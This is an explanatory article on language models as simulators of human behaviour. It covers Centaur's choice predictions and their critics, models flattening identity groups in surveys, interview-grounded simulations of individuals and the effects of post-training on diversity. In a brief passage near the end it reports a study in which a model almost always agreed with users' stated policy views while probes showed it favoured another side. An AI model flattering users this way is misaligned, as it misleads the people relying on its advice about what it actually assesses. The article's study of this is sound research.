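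Centaur also predicted people's choices better than specialised models in some altered experiments. In one task, participants choose spaceships that take them to planets with treasure. When a new experiment replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur's loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the specialised model (lower is better). The gap was wider when a third slot machine was added to a game with two, with losses of 0.42 for Centaur and 0.98 for the specialised model. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (2024), reports that Centaur's uncertainty also helped to predict how long people took to respond, and that its internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did.

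### Is Centaur a theory of the mind?

Centaur might predict people's choices well without capturing what produces them. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an instruction to always output the letter J. Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat those of the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and doesn't understand the instructions.

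The instruction to output J is a poor test of this, because the real participants never received it and the record of their earlier choices shows them pressing other keys. A good predictor of those participants should ignore the instruction. Liu and Ding's better evidence is that Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when it received only the list of earlier choices.

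Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on smaller models trained on the same data. When they kept participants' choices but substituted generic text for what participants saw and the feedback they got, the models lost 75.7 per cent of what they had learned and did worse than chance. So the models do use the details of the task. Models about a hundredth the size of Centaur could match it on new participants in familiar experiments, although larger models were clearly better on new kinds of experiment.

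Predicting a person's choices one at a time is much easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. Suppose a participant chooses one slot machine for 55 rounds, then notices that the other pays better and chooses it for the remaining 45. A program that always repeats the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it would never switch machines if it played by itself.

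Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar problem when they let Centaur respond to its own earlier choices. In a game where the better machine changed halfway through, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted choices less well but adapted more. In another task, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur didn't reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task, so the result may depend on how researchers run the simulation and measure exploration. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more optimistic, saying that data from models like Centaur are often hard to distinguish from human data.

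Even perfect imitation wouldn't show that Centaur works like a mind. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave general language models information about the rewards in the spaceship task and got a fit close to Centaur's without training them on participants' choices. They had to estimate the fit differently, so the comparison is rough. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks basic human limitations and behaves implausibly when the instructions are absurd. It also argues that the main goal of cognitive science is explanation, and that successful prediction isn't the same thing.

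Binz and colleagues describe a predictive model as only a first step towards a unified theory, and show how it can help with the next step. In one experiment, participants chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used another AI model to generate a rule for these choices, in which people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, where people followed a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers so replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two strategies. The new model fitted the data as well as Centaur, and people can understand it.

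Oh and Gobet defend a similar use of such models, though they don't consider them theories of cognition. They think the models can estimate how predictable behaviour is in a given experiment, and therefore how much a theory still has to explain. But a model's score shows only that behaviour is at least that predictable, since a better model might predict it more accurately.

### Speaking for a group

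Some companies and researchers replace survey participants with language models told to answer as a member of some group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares four models from 2023 with 3,200 people, using 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some of the people answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

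The models' answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to the group's own answers. The researchers asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society, and made 24 comparisons for each identity, using six measures on each of four models. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The effect didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

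Wang and colleagues' explanation is that people rarely state their identity in what they write online, and texts that do mention an identity may well be by outsiders writing about the group. This means a model can't easily learn which texts came from group members. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of real group members, presumably because people's names appear next to what they write.

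The models also gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. In 100 answers sorted into five categories, the two GPT models typically covered only three. Making the models choose words more randomly didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

Later evidence suggests that this flattening comes more from the four models' further training as assistants than from the training loss, which Wang and colleagues blame. Their explanation, that the loss rewards only the most likely answers, is doubtful because logarithmic loss also rewards accurate probabilities for unusual ones. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that post-trained models wrote much less varied stories than their base models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the effect of a given post-training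 method on variety can depend on the data.

### Simulating individuals from interviews

A model can simulate people much better when it knows more about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys, played games for real money and took part in experiments. A language model then used information about each person to predict answers it hadn't seen. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

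| Measure | Given demographics only | Given interview and survey answers | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on survey questions | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (repeating their own answers) |
| Spread of answers | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
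| Average error in economic games | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 (repeating their own choices) |

Simulations based on interviews alone predicted people's survey answers with 69.4 per cent accuracy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites the study's original headline figure, that the simulations reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone is right 59.3 per cent of the time, which is already 75 per cent as accurate as the participants, so the headline figure is less impressive than it sounds. Measured from that baseline, demographics close a twentieth of the gap to the participants' own consistency, interviews alone close half, and interviews combined with surveys close two thirds.

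These results are consistent with those of Wang and colleagues, who gave the models little more than a label. Park and colleagues' simulations were also flattened when they used only demographics, even with a far newer model. The interviews supplied facts about each person that no demographic label contains. They contained the explicit answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

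Even the best-informed simulations made people seem more predictable than they are. The simulated people held opinions that were too consistent and reacted too strongly in experiments. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect's size, so a researcher who relied on an effect exaggerated by a factor of 4.9 would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed.

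Aiming for high accuracy on individuals can even encourage flattening. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who fit some description support a policy, and nothing else is known about them. Answering "yes" for everyone is right 60 per cent of the time. Answering "yes" for a random 60 per cent and "no" for the rest reproduces the group's split of opinion, but is right for only about 52 per cent of individuals.

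### What models contain but don't express

A model simulating survey respondents may give too narrow a range of answers even though it has information about the full range. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested 100 pairs, each matching a description of a person with a survey question, and ran each pair 50 times. For 57 pairs, the model gave the same answer every time. When the researchers specified how often it should give each answer, it still gave one answer more than 94 per cent of the time. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) therefore distinguishes adding up many simulated interviews from estimating the distribution of opinion directly.

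Post-training seems to be part of the cause here too. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) used a larger successor to Psych-101 and found that post-training made models behave less like people, regardless of model size or post-training method. The effect has grown in newer models, even though base models have kept improving. This makes sense if post-training aims to produce a good assistant, since people in psychological experiments are often inconsistent and make mistakes.

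A model's answers can also leave out its own opinions. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) trained linear probes to identify which side of a policy question a model favours. One model, Ministral, almost always agreed with the user's stated view, but a probe was still 88 per cent accurate at identifying the side the model itself favoured, compared with a baseline of 53 per cent.

Researchers could find out where information went missing by testing one survey question in several ways. Suppose every simulated member of a group says "yes", while 40 per cent of the real members say "no". If the model gives the right percentages when asked for them directly, it has the information but loses it when it simulates individual members. If only the base model produces the right mixture of answers, post-training is the likely cause. If neither test produces the right percentages, researchers probably need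 to collect new data.

The economic games may be an example of missing data. Neither interviews nor surveys helped the simulations predict how participants would behave when real money was at stake, and even a model trained on other participants' choices predicted the same choice for nearly everyone. Park and colleagues suggest asking people how they would divide hypothetical sums between themselves and others, which may reveal more about their generosity than a two-hour interview about their lives.
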